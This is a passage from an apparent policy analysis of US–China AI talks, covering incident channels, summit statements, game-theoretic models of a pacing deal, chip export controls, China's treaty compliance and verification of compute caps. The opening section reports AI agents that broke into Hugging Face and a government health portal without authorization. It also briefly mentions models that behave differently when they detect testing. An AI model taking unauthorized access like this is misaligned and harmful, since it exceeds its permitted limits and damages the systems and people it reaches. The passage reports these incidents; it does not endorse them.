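An incident channel needs a threshold, and the experts who spoke to VOA suggested different ones. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected governments to send an alert when an AI agent gained unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The two thresholds can give different answers for the same incident:

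| Incident | Triolo's threshold | Chan's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into the American company Hugging Face in July 2026 | Alert | Unclear |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal | No alert, because it happened in a third country | Unclear |
| An accidental attack shuts down a hospital in China (hypothetical) | Alert | Alert |

Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings, but many more. It would have required Washington to tell Beijing about a break-in that affected an American company, which an American official might see as none of China's business. Chan's threshold is easier to accept but might delay a warning until after the damage.

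Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would separate accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. A government might report an accident, but it would be unlikely to report an attack its own intelligence service had ordered, so the channel is more useful for loss of control than for espionage. She thought both leaders should learn quickly of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

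A warning also has to pass through several hands. Suppose a company notices a serious incident with probability d, reports a noticed incident to its government with probability r, and the government passes a report on to the other country with probability s. Then:

P(alert) = d × r × s

With invented values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the other government would hear of only 20% of serious incidents. If a law requiring companies to report raised r from 0.5 to 0.9, that share would rise to 36% with the same channel. This is why Triolo wants each country to first make its own companies report such incidents. China's chatbot rules do not yet require this.

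Detection can also be slow. OpenAI says it concluded about a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended that its agents had probably carried it out. Before then, even an honest government with a dedicated hotline could not have warned anyone that the attackers were OpenAI's agents.

To help the other country protect itself, a government would have to explain what the system did and which flaw it used, and a rival could learn from both. Triolo thought the channel could be useful when tensions were high, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. If they don't trust each other to do so, their warnings may be too vague to use.

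McGuire thought the current US–China relationship might not allow much more than the September results. Those results are modest, but incident notification could still prevent one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

### Bessent's November speech

On November 10, in New York, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue's purpose. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes the speech, which the Treasury released. He expected the two countries to do three things:

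- exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release;
- exchange best practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology;
- set up a direct channel so that either country could promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models.

The first, an exchange of tests, could matter most in the long run. A red line on dangerous capabilities would require both governments to agree on what to measure and how, and the exchange would be a natural place to begin. It would not itself be a limit, since a country could share its tests and then release a model that fails them. If Beijing wanted to keep a red line possible, it could send people who run such tests at any of several Chinese institutes.

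Both governments would also have to reveal something about how they test models. A detailed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons can itself contain dangerous information, and a test of hacking ability may show which attacks its designers know about. The two sides could start with less sensitive questions, such as how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

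Bessent warned that the United States and China "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He presented the dialogue as a way to manage risks while both sides continued to compete, which leaves no obvious room for limiting the pace of AI development.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

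Trump and Xi met again on November 19, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of the agreement, all from the same interview:

1. Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
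2. SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
3. "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are very different rules. Suppose an officer orders a swarm of drones to attack a naval base, and for the next six hours the drones choose their own targets. The third version allows this, because a human launched the operation. The first forbids it unless a human takes part in choosing the targets. The second might allow it, depending on whether "action" means the whole attack or each strike.

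China's account includes none of the three. Global Times, citing Xinhua, reported only that Xi repeated his call to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (volny.centrum.cz) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account also mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

Xi may have made a military promise that Beijing left out of its general summary. China had told the UN in 2025 that it opposed lethal weapons that operate without human intervention, so such a promise would have fit its public position. But Bessent may have applied Xi's usual words about human control to military decisions. The Lima meeting makes this second explanation more likely, because Beijing included the specific promise in its own summary of that meeting. Until it does the same for Shenzhen, the agreement Bessent described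 is weaker evidence of a Chinese commitment than the nuclear statement, although the agreement would cover much more.

It would also be harder to keep, because both governments may want weapons that react faster than a human can, whereas neither wants an automatic nuclear war. About seven weeks before Bessent's interview, the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a reposted Epoch Times story. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Negotiators would still have to define "major" and decide how much a human must do.

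The three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen produced a shared text on nuclear war, not AI. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes its statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Bessent also reported a "very robust discussion" of containing the growth of nuclear weapons. If that discussion led to real arms talks, Beijing would be conceding something it had long resisted, which would matter more than repeating the Lima promise.

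Trump sounded more open to regulation afterwards than he had in September, when he refused to slow down. Frudd quotes him as saying of Xi and himself, "We both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes". He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and he said that "whoever wins SI wins". He did not say which regulations he meant. They might be a first step towards limits on dangerous capabilities, or only the testing and alerts already under discussion.

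In the same CNBC interview, Bessent claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. That is false, since OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It is also unhelpful for a senior official involved in the talks to believe this, because the incident channel will work only if Washington is willing to report accidents that American systems cause.

### What is operating

The agreements differ in what they would limit and in how far they have got:

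| Outcome | Kind of limit | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Limit on use | Both governments have stated it; there is no way to check it |
| Protocol against misuse by non-state actors, May 2026 | Limit on use, but only by third parties | Bessent said the two sides would set it up; its status is unclear |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | None | Both governments have agreed to it; the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen |
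| Incident channel, September 2026 | Incident notification | Both governments have agreed to it; it is unclear whether it works yet |
| Exchange of testing methods, November 2026 | None, though it could prepare for a red line | Bessent said he expected it |
| Human involvement in major military operations, November 2026 | Limit on use | Bessent reported it; China's account leaves it out |

None of these outcomes limits what a lab may build or how quickly it may improve its models.

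In the September texts, the two governments promised another exchange by or in November. If the conversation between Trump and Xi counts, they met that schedule. But neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of the officials and experts who would have to settle the threshold for alerts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the Shenzhen meeting that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or explain what would happen after an alert. The two governments could have settled these details privately, but companies would still need to know when to report an incident.

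The US and Chinese militaries already hold technical talks on safety. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communications met in Washington on November 2 and 3, and another, on avoiding dangerous encounters at sea and in the air, met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20. The Shanghai meeting began two days after Washington tightened its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, so the chip dispute did not stop Beijing from attending. The AI channel is newer, but it could also have a named working group and a set meeting date.

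Disagreement among American officials could also delay an AI agreement, especially since Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, have differed over chip restrictions. The two militaries are working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, which Beijing made public after Xi's September visit. Progress has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves, according to a South China Morning Post report that The Korea Times cites.

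Relations had become tenser by early December. Washington warned American companies that doing business in China had become riskier, and Beijing accused it of "smearing" the country, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. On December 4 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman spoke of a "technological iron curtain". News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) adds that Beijing has proposed export controls on some Chinese AI tools capable of hacking. Both governments therefore worry about who gets such tools, which gives the dialogue at least a practical subject.

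Trump and Xi plan to meet again on December 14 and 15 at the G20 summit near Miami. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investment site, cites a South China Morning Post report that lists AI regulation among the topics, along with trade and Taiwan. At the summit, the two presidents could make the incident channel much more credible without giving up much if they named the office on each side that will run it and at least one kind of accident that both countries must report.

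## What terms China might accept

The agreements Trump and Xi have reached so far require little of China. To get a limit on frontier models, Washington would have to offer terms that Beijing would prefer to a continued race. How good the terms must be depends partly on how far behind China is and whether its leaders expect to catch up.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of what models can do, then measures how long Chinese models take to match American scores. Since 2023, the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. In December 2025, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, slightly more than a Google model from March (144.0), while the best American model had reached 154. DeepSeek-V3.2's score could plausibly have been between 141 and 147, so the lag calculated for any single model is a rough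 estimate.

Later estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* finds that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds about the same gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and the best closed models, though only for hacking and related skills.

The gap looks small on other measures. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. The estimate compares the top Chinese and American scores (81.1 and 83.4) on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March and called it "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). The 2.7% comes from Arena, where people compare models' answers.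 The leading American model had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model had 1,464. If the points work like chess ratings, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

These percentages are compatible with a gap of half a year, because two models can score almost the same on ordinary questions and differ much more on difficult work. The gap in months is more useful for judging a limit on pace. But a Chinese official who believes the percentages may think China has nearly caught up and see less reason to stop.

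The gap in computing power is much larger. The American advantage is roughly 16 to 1, according to 80,000 Hours. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that an advantage of about this size in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months in models, and that Chinese developers recover roughly half of that lead by distilling American models. The compute advantage may also persist. Heffernan cites a projection that five large American companies would spend $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for China's major players.

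### Why the kind of pause matters

A freeze on both countries would keep American models about half a year ahead for as long as it lasted, which would suit the United States much better than China.

A pause with a fixed ceiling would stop a country only when it reached the ceiling. If the ceiling were the current American level, Chinese labs could reach it in six or seven months at their recent pace, while American labs waited. In a 12-month pause, both sides would then wait for the remaining five or six months.

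But China might not keep what it gained after the pause ended, because American companies would still have far more computing power and could soon pull ahead again. Qian argues that China's abundant electricity would not change this during a slowdown, because its labs are short of advanced chips and memory, not power. A pause would give China a lasting benefit only if it also limited the growth of computing power, or lasted long enough for Chinese chipmakers to catch up.

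### How much fear a deal requires

A simple model shows how the terms and the fear of catastrophe combine. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to China, coming second is worth 20, and a catastrophe is worth −100. China has a 0.3 chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and it believes that the risk of catastrophe is r. Racing is then worth:

(1 − r) × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20) − 100r = 44 − 144r

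China prefers a deal if the deal is worth more than this:

| Chance of winning | Value of the deal | Risk above which China accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20, the same as coming second | 17% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 40 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 19% |

With better terms, China might accept a deal even if it thought the risk was much lower. If it puts the risk at 5%, it rejects the deal worth 30 and accepts the one worth 40. But if Kyle Chan is right that Chinese policymakers see rapid self-improvement as far off, they may put the risk at 1% or 2% and reject even the deal worth 40. News that China is catching up makes a deal harder, because a country with an even chance of winning must put the risk almost twice as high to accept the same terms (last row).

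The model leaves out several things that matter:

- A deal might not remove the danger. If a 5% risk of catastrophe remained, the deal worth 30 would be worth only 23.5, and China would need to put the risk of racing above 14% to accept.
- Coming second might be worse than the model assumes. If it were worth 0, China would accept the deal worth 30 at any risk above zero, because the deal would spare it a likely defeat. A deal that left China second would then be worthless to it.
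- China might prefer to sign and cheat, or to let the Americans slow down alone.
- Washington has to accept too. With the same payoffs and a 0.7 chance of winning, it would need to put the risk above 20% to accept a deal worth 40.

The last point supports critics who see Washington as the main obstacle, since a leader has to fear catastrophe more than a follower does to accept the same deal. But the two countries may not value winning, losing or catastrophe equally, so the model can't show that these critics are right.

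### Salib's threat

In October 2026 Simon Goldstein and Salib argued that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. In their model, such a deal is worth 20, and China accepts it only if it believes the risk is above 17%. Chinese leaders have given no sign that they think the risk is that high, so they would probably refuse.

The paper subtitled "Trade Throttling for Pacing" concludes that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The subtitle suggests an exchange in which Washington would drop the throttling if Beijing agreed to slow down. The threat would work by making refusal worse for China. If throttling lowered the value of racing by 10 points, racing would be worth 34 − 144r, where r is the risk, and China would accept the deal worth 30 at any risk above about 3%. Raising the deal's value from 30 to 40 would have the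 same effect, but the threat doesn't require Washington to give anything up.

Chips are the obvious thing for Washington to restrict, because China's labs want more of them than its own industry can supply. Washington could also restrict other trade. There are at least three objections to threatening either restriction.

China can retaliate by restricting rare-earth exports. RUSI's *Xi-Trump Pause on Rare-Earths Tariff Shields AI Bubble Temporarily* says China controls about 85% of global rare-earth refining and 90% of rare-earth magnet production. When Beijing restricted shipments in 2025, Washington had to delay a major expansion of its export controls, according to The Wire China (2025). ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* says China has also reduced its dependence on the American market and become a more confident negotiator. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, points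 out that the United States depends less on the Chinese economy than China depends on the global economy. But to use that difference, Washington would need other countries to restrict their trade with China too.

A threat also has to come with a believable promise to stop if China agrees to a deal. If Beijing expects Washington to hold back China's AI industry regardless, it gains nothing by agreeing. Chinese officials already describe American controls as containment, so they would want the controls to end early in the deal, while Washington would want Chinese labs to slow down first. The two governments could exchange small steps, but they would need a way to check each one.

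Finally, throttling can strengthen the industry it aims to hold back. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the chip controls of October 2022 greatly accelerated China's push for technological self-reliance. The threat of throttling is therefore likely to work better for a few years than for decades, as Chinese companies learn to do without American products.

Falcucci makes a more modest objection in his letter. He accepts that the case for export controls may be sound, but thinks that putting them first leaves negotiators less room to maneuver. He would begin with what both countries stand to lose. Washington could do that and still keep the threat of controls in reserve.

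### Better offers

Washington could make a deal more attractive instead of making refusal worse. The main possibilities differ in what they would cost each side:

| Offer | Why China might want it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Access to American chips | Its labs are short of computing power | The chips would help China race if the deal failed |
| Shared benefits, such as medicines that AI helps discover | China would gain from advanced AI without winning the race | China would have to rely on the leader to keep sharing |
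| Equal caps on training runs | Neither country is second by rule | The United States would give up much of its advantage |
| A ban on superintelligence, with open competition in other AI | China could keep spreading AI through its economy | The two sides would have to agree where the line is |
| An end to bans on each other's models | Chinese companies would keep foreign customers | Both governments fear spying and cyberattacks |

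Washington has already traded access to chips for concessions, but from American chipmakers rather than Beijing. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes an August 2025 deal that let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain AI chips to China if 15% of the revenue went to the American Treasury. That December the administration approved sales of the more capable H200. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that companies had not finalized any H200 sales and that China's own policy was an impediment, The Washington Times reported in May 2026. Beijing is unlikely to concede much in return for chips that it discourages its companies from buying.

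An equal cap on both countries is the best answer to Goldstein and Salib's objection. MIRI's draft treaty includes one, but sets it so low that both countries would have to give up plans for larger models. A higher cap would require less of China and let it catch up, but would also permit more dangerous systems. An equal cap would hurt American companies more, so the US government would be more likely to accept one if it were already frightened.

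A ban limited to superintelligence might require both countries to give up less than broader limits would. RealClearWire (2025) proposes that they keep competing over ordinary commercial AI, including systems for discovering drugs, while ensuring that nobody builds superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Such a ban would suit China's economic plans and fits Gao Wen's view that development matters most but some systems need restrictions. But it would be hard to define, because the same general-purpose models serve both commercial uses and the pursuit of superintelligence.

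In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026), MacCarthy suggests using the official AI dialogue to stop the two countries from banning each other's models. A ban would also hurt American businesses, since Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Beijing seems interested. After Washington ordered its civilian agencies in October to stop using Chinese AI, the Commerce Ministry demanded an end to the restrictions and, in the same sentence, hoped Washington would "make good use" of the dialogue (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Market access would be a natural request for China to make there, but it is probably worth too little to persuade it to slow AI development.

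In *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, Bill Bishop proposes only quarterly official talks about dangers that neither country can fully prevent alone. Neither would have to compromise its legitimate technological interests. China could easily accept these terms because it would not have to slow its AI development.

What to offer China also depends on how Beijing understands the problem. Kendra Schaefer says in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. An equal cap fits that position, but a deal with the stated purpose of keeping China behind would not, even if it came with chips. The Center for American Progress thinks a pacing deal requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust, but Chinese negotiators would still have to explain the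 terms at home. An American who met Party advisers in Beijing describes one obstacle in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. When he mentioned how Washington and Moscow had built up nuclear coordination, his counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### The November chip rule

On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, which Chinese companies had been getting around by renting American chips in data centers abroad. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license if they know a data center anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries.

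The rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's newer, more advanced chips, which are faster. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that report their shipments.

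The rule could hurt Chinese labs considerably. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented foreign capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. If the 16-to-1 ratio counts that capacity as Chinese, losing all of it would raise the ratio to about 21 to 1. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Investors were worried too. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reports that Hong Kong's technology index fell 13% in two weeks, though the fall began before the rule came out.

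China's Foreign Ministry called the US rule curbing China's access to AI chips coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for "consultation and cooperation", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Chinese experts in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* said the rule would not stop China's steady development in AI, though the Commerce Ministry's threat suggests that officials were more concerned.

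Two days later Beijing was much more restrained. Its account of the Shenzhen meeting called for cooperation on AI safety and did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi may have wanted to avoid further export controls. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and should hold off on reimposing rare-earth controls to preserve the trade truce, which runs until January 10.

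It is less clear that Washington meant the rule as leverage for a deal. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often makes technology threats before meeting Xi. But Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, wrote on X that the controversy over Nvidia's Jensen Huang had driven the rule. If he is right, Beijing has little reason to think that a concession on AI safety would get the rule lifted.

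Controls like these can make China more or less likely to accept a deal. Suppose they reduced China's chance of winning in the model from 0.3 to 0.2. Racing would then be worth 36 − 136r, and China would accept the deal worth 30 at any risk above about 4%, down from 10%. But if anger at the controls also reduced the value of a deal with Washington to 20, the threshold would rise to about 12%, making agreement less likely than without them. McGuire, who wants a larger American lead before bargaining, is counting on the first effect to be stronger.

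Export controls on American chips have not stopped Chinese labs from building powerful models, but they still give Washington something to trade. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby thinks the controls have failed, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026). That is too strong if the estimates of computing power are roughly right, since China might be much closer to the United States if it had unlimited access to American chips.

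The November rule may even have improved what Washington can offer. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says officials will decide license applications case by case, so they can relax the rule without repealing it. Katten reports that, according to the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also central to the AI talks. Washington could license Chinese companies to rent computing power if they accept the same pre-release tests as American companies. It could end a company's access to rented chips for breaking the terms, which it could not do with chips already sold to China. Beijing might refuse because it does not want its labs to depend on American permission, although it seems to have tolerated their renting American chips until now.

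## Whether China would keep an agreement

Better terms might persuade Beijing to sign a limit on AI, but the limit would protect nobody if China then broke it. Hawks and coordination advocates both cite China's past promises as evidence. Four of those promises resemble an AI limit in different ways: a pledge about hacking, a ban on a chemical that private factories make, a ban on nuclear tests, and a trade deal with a numerical target.

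### The hacking pledge of 2015

In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their countries' companies. Hackers, like AI researchers, work on ordinary computers, and a government can easily deny knowing what they do.

Chinese hacking of companies did fall. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) cites the security company FireEye, which recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. But FireEye's report, *Red Line Drawn*, dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye also found 13 suspected Chinese groups breaking into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between late 2015 and mid-2016.

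American officials credited the decline in hacking to their indictments and sanctions as well as the pledge. MIT Technology Review reports a theory that commercial theft may never have been a priority for China's central government, in which case Xi gave up little. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests the hackers may have become stealthier or changed targets. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defense, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

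Fortune (2016) quotes a senior American official who was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying, and in 2018 American officials accused China of breaking the pledge. The pledge may have contributed to a real but temporary fall in hacking. Nobody can tell how much, because FireEye's count would fall whether hackers stopped or became harder to detect.

### A banned chemical in the air

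From 2010, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned worldwide production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) showed that production had continued despite the ban.

Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes of CFC-11 whenever polluted air passed over them, and after 2012 the spikes grew. The scientists used weather data to simulate how the plumes had traveled and traced them to Shandong, Hebei and neighboring provinces, as they explain in Dialogue Earth. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, eastern China emitted about 7,000 metric tons more CFC-11 per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was 40 to 60% of the estimated global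 increase.

The study couldn't identify the industry responsible, but the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports that Chinese foam makers were using the gas. It adds that the authorities had found and closed some illegal plants. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level.

Advocates can fairly say that China corrected the violation after foreigners exposed it. Hawks can reply that factories broke the ban for years in a country that polices its companies closely. Beijing had little to gain from illegal foam, so the case is a better guide to how the government would treat a company that broke an AI limit than to whether the government would break one itself. The discovery was also slow, with about six years between the start of the rise and the study that located it. The Conversation (2019) notes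 gaps in the monitoring network.

### A test that may not have happened

China and the United States both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and it has never entered into force. China's last acknowledged test was also in 1996.

In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, claimed that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and was hiding such tests by "decoupling", or setting off the explosion in a large cavity to muffle the shock. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan had detected a magnitude 2.75 event at China's main test site, about 450 miles away. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organization that watches for nuclear tests, thought the signal was consistent with an explosion but too weak to rule out a natural event. The test-ban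 organization, which runs the station, said it could not determine the cause. China called the accusation groundless and said Washington wanted a pretext to resume its own tests.

The United States and China may disagree about what they promised. In NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis points out that the nuclear test ban treaty does not define an explosion, so China and Russia may believe it permits very small chain reactions.

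The dispute has continued. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report of quiet talks about China's arsenal, held while there were doubts about its compliance. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that the United States set off an underground chemical explosion in September to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions.

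China appears to have kept to the part of the ban that foreign instruments can check, since those instruments would clearly detect a large test. It is not known whether China has kept to the rest.

### The purchases China didn't make

The Phase One trade deal of January 2020 was much easier to check, because customs offices count imports. China promised to buy $502.4 billion of American goods and services over two years and bought $288.8 billion, or 57% of the target, according to Cattle Range (2022), a livestock news site. Bown (2022), in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, points out that these purchases included none of the promised increase.

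Bown partly blames the pandemic. In an interview with The Diplomat (2022), he also called the target "unrealistic from the start" and mentioned Boeing's trouble selling planes after problems with its 737 MAX. China had little reason to try harder. Most of the American tariffs stayed in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's trade deal with China turned out to be a huge, costly* (2022), so keeping the promise brought China little relief, and Washington had already imposed much of the punishment it could threaten.

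A purchase target is a poor comparison for a cap on AI training, because a pandemic can explain why a government bought too little but not why it trained a forbidden model. But the deal shows that detecting every violation is not enough when violations have few consequences.

### When promises hold

| Promise | Could outsiders check it? | Who had to comply | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commercial hacking | Partly, through security companies | Dozens of hacking groups | Intrusions fell, starting before the pledge; Washington later alleged violations |
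| No CFC-11 | Yes, from neighboring countries, but slowly | Scattered factories | Factories broke the ban; emissions fell after the exposure |
| No nuclear tests | Only for larger explosions | The military | No known large test since 1996; one disputed small one |
| Phase One purchases | Yes, almost at once | Importers throughout the economy | China met 57% of the target |

Four cases can't show which conditions matter most, but they suggest that China is more likely to keep a promise if outsiders can prove a violation, Beijing controls the people who must comply, it gains little by cheating, and it expects a penalty. Beijing would have good control over compliance with a cap on large training runs, because only a few companies have enough chips for them and officials can easily find those companies. But it could gain a lot by cheating, because it wants advanced AI far more than it wanted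 illegal foam. Any serious cheating would therefore probably be a state decision, like a secret nuclear test.

Chinese negotiators could also doubt whether the United States would keep an agreement. In 2018 it left the Iran nuclear deal, to which China was a party, although international inspectors had found that Iran was complying. It has also left the Paris climate agreement twice. An AI agreement that one president signs could end under the next, as Biden's executive order on AI did. This risk gives Beijing a reason to hide some chips as insurance, which would break the agreement. Both countries would have less reason to hide chips if withdrawal required long notice and inspections continued during that period.

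### How inspectors could check a cap

Suppose both countries agreed that nobody may train a model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat checking this as an accounting problem:

1. Each country declares its AI chips. Inspectors visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove them unseen. They also track new chips from the factory.
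2. Inspectors set aside sites with too few chips for a forbidden run.
3. Every other site keeps a log of what its chips have done. Inspectors rerun a sample of the logged jobs in a data center that both sides trust, to see whether the log is honest.
4. They add up the hours of chip time that the log doesn't convincingly explain. If too few remain for a forbidden run, the site passes.

A high cap is much easier to check than a low one, because a site has to account for less of its chip time. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform about 990 trillion operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that (an assumption), a chip performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, and reaching the cap of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty would take about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 such chips runs 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. To rule out a forbidden run, it would have to account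 for more than 90% of those hours, or more than 99% over a year. With a cap of 10²⁶, the same site could leave 80% of a year's hours unexplained and still not have enough for a forbidden run.

Inspectors also need evidence that doesn't come from the operator's log, such as electricity use. During training, chips usually alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and power use rises and falls with each cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated using a meter outside the operator's control to detect this rhythm. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

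They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. The most effective, extreme variation in the amount of work per step, concealed it in up to 73% of the five-minute observations. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model this way also took 93 to 267% more computing power. These results are encouraging, but they come from a model of a data center rather than a real one, and the meter also flags other work with a similar rhythm.

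Monitoring could also be built into the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those most useful for checking a treaty are the least developed. Secure meters inside chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. H100s already contain counters that record their operations, but these were designed to help find faults, not to withstand a government's attempts to falsify them. Beijing would also have to trust the meters in American chips, and Washington would have to trust those in Chinese chips.

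Researchers mostly think it could become possible to verify a cap on training in large data centers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) expects this within a few years if governments make a serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent methods, but warns that states could probably get around the technical ones until research advances. Interviews, whistleblower programs and ordinary spying are available sooner, so an agreement signed next year would depend mainly on these and on inspectors walking through data centers.

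### Where cheating would be easiest

All of this works only at sites that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail. The table combines their account of what a site looks like from outside with the time it would need, on the assumptions above, to exceed each cap:

| H100s | Visible signs | Time to exceed 10²⁴ | Time to exceed 10²⁶ |
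|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-meter container | 10 months | 80 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling plant | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | Much larger; difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 1 month |

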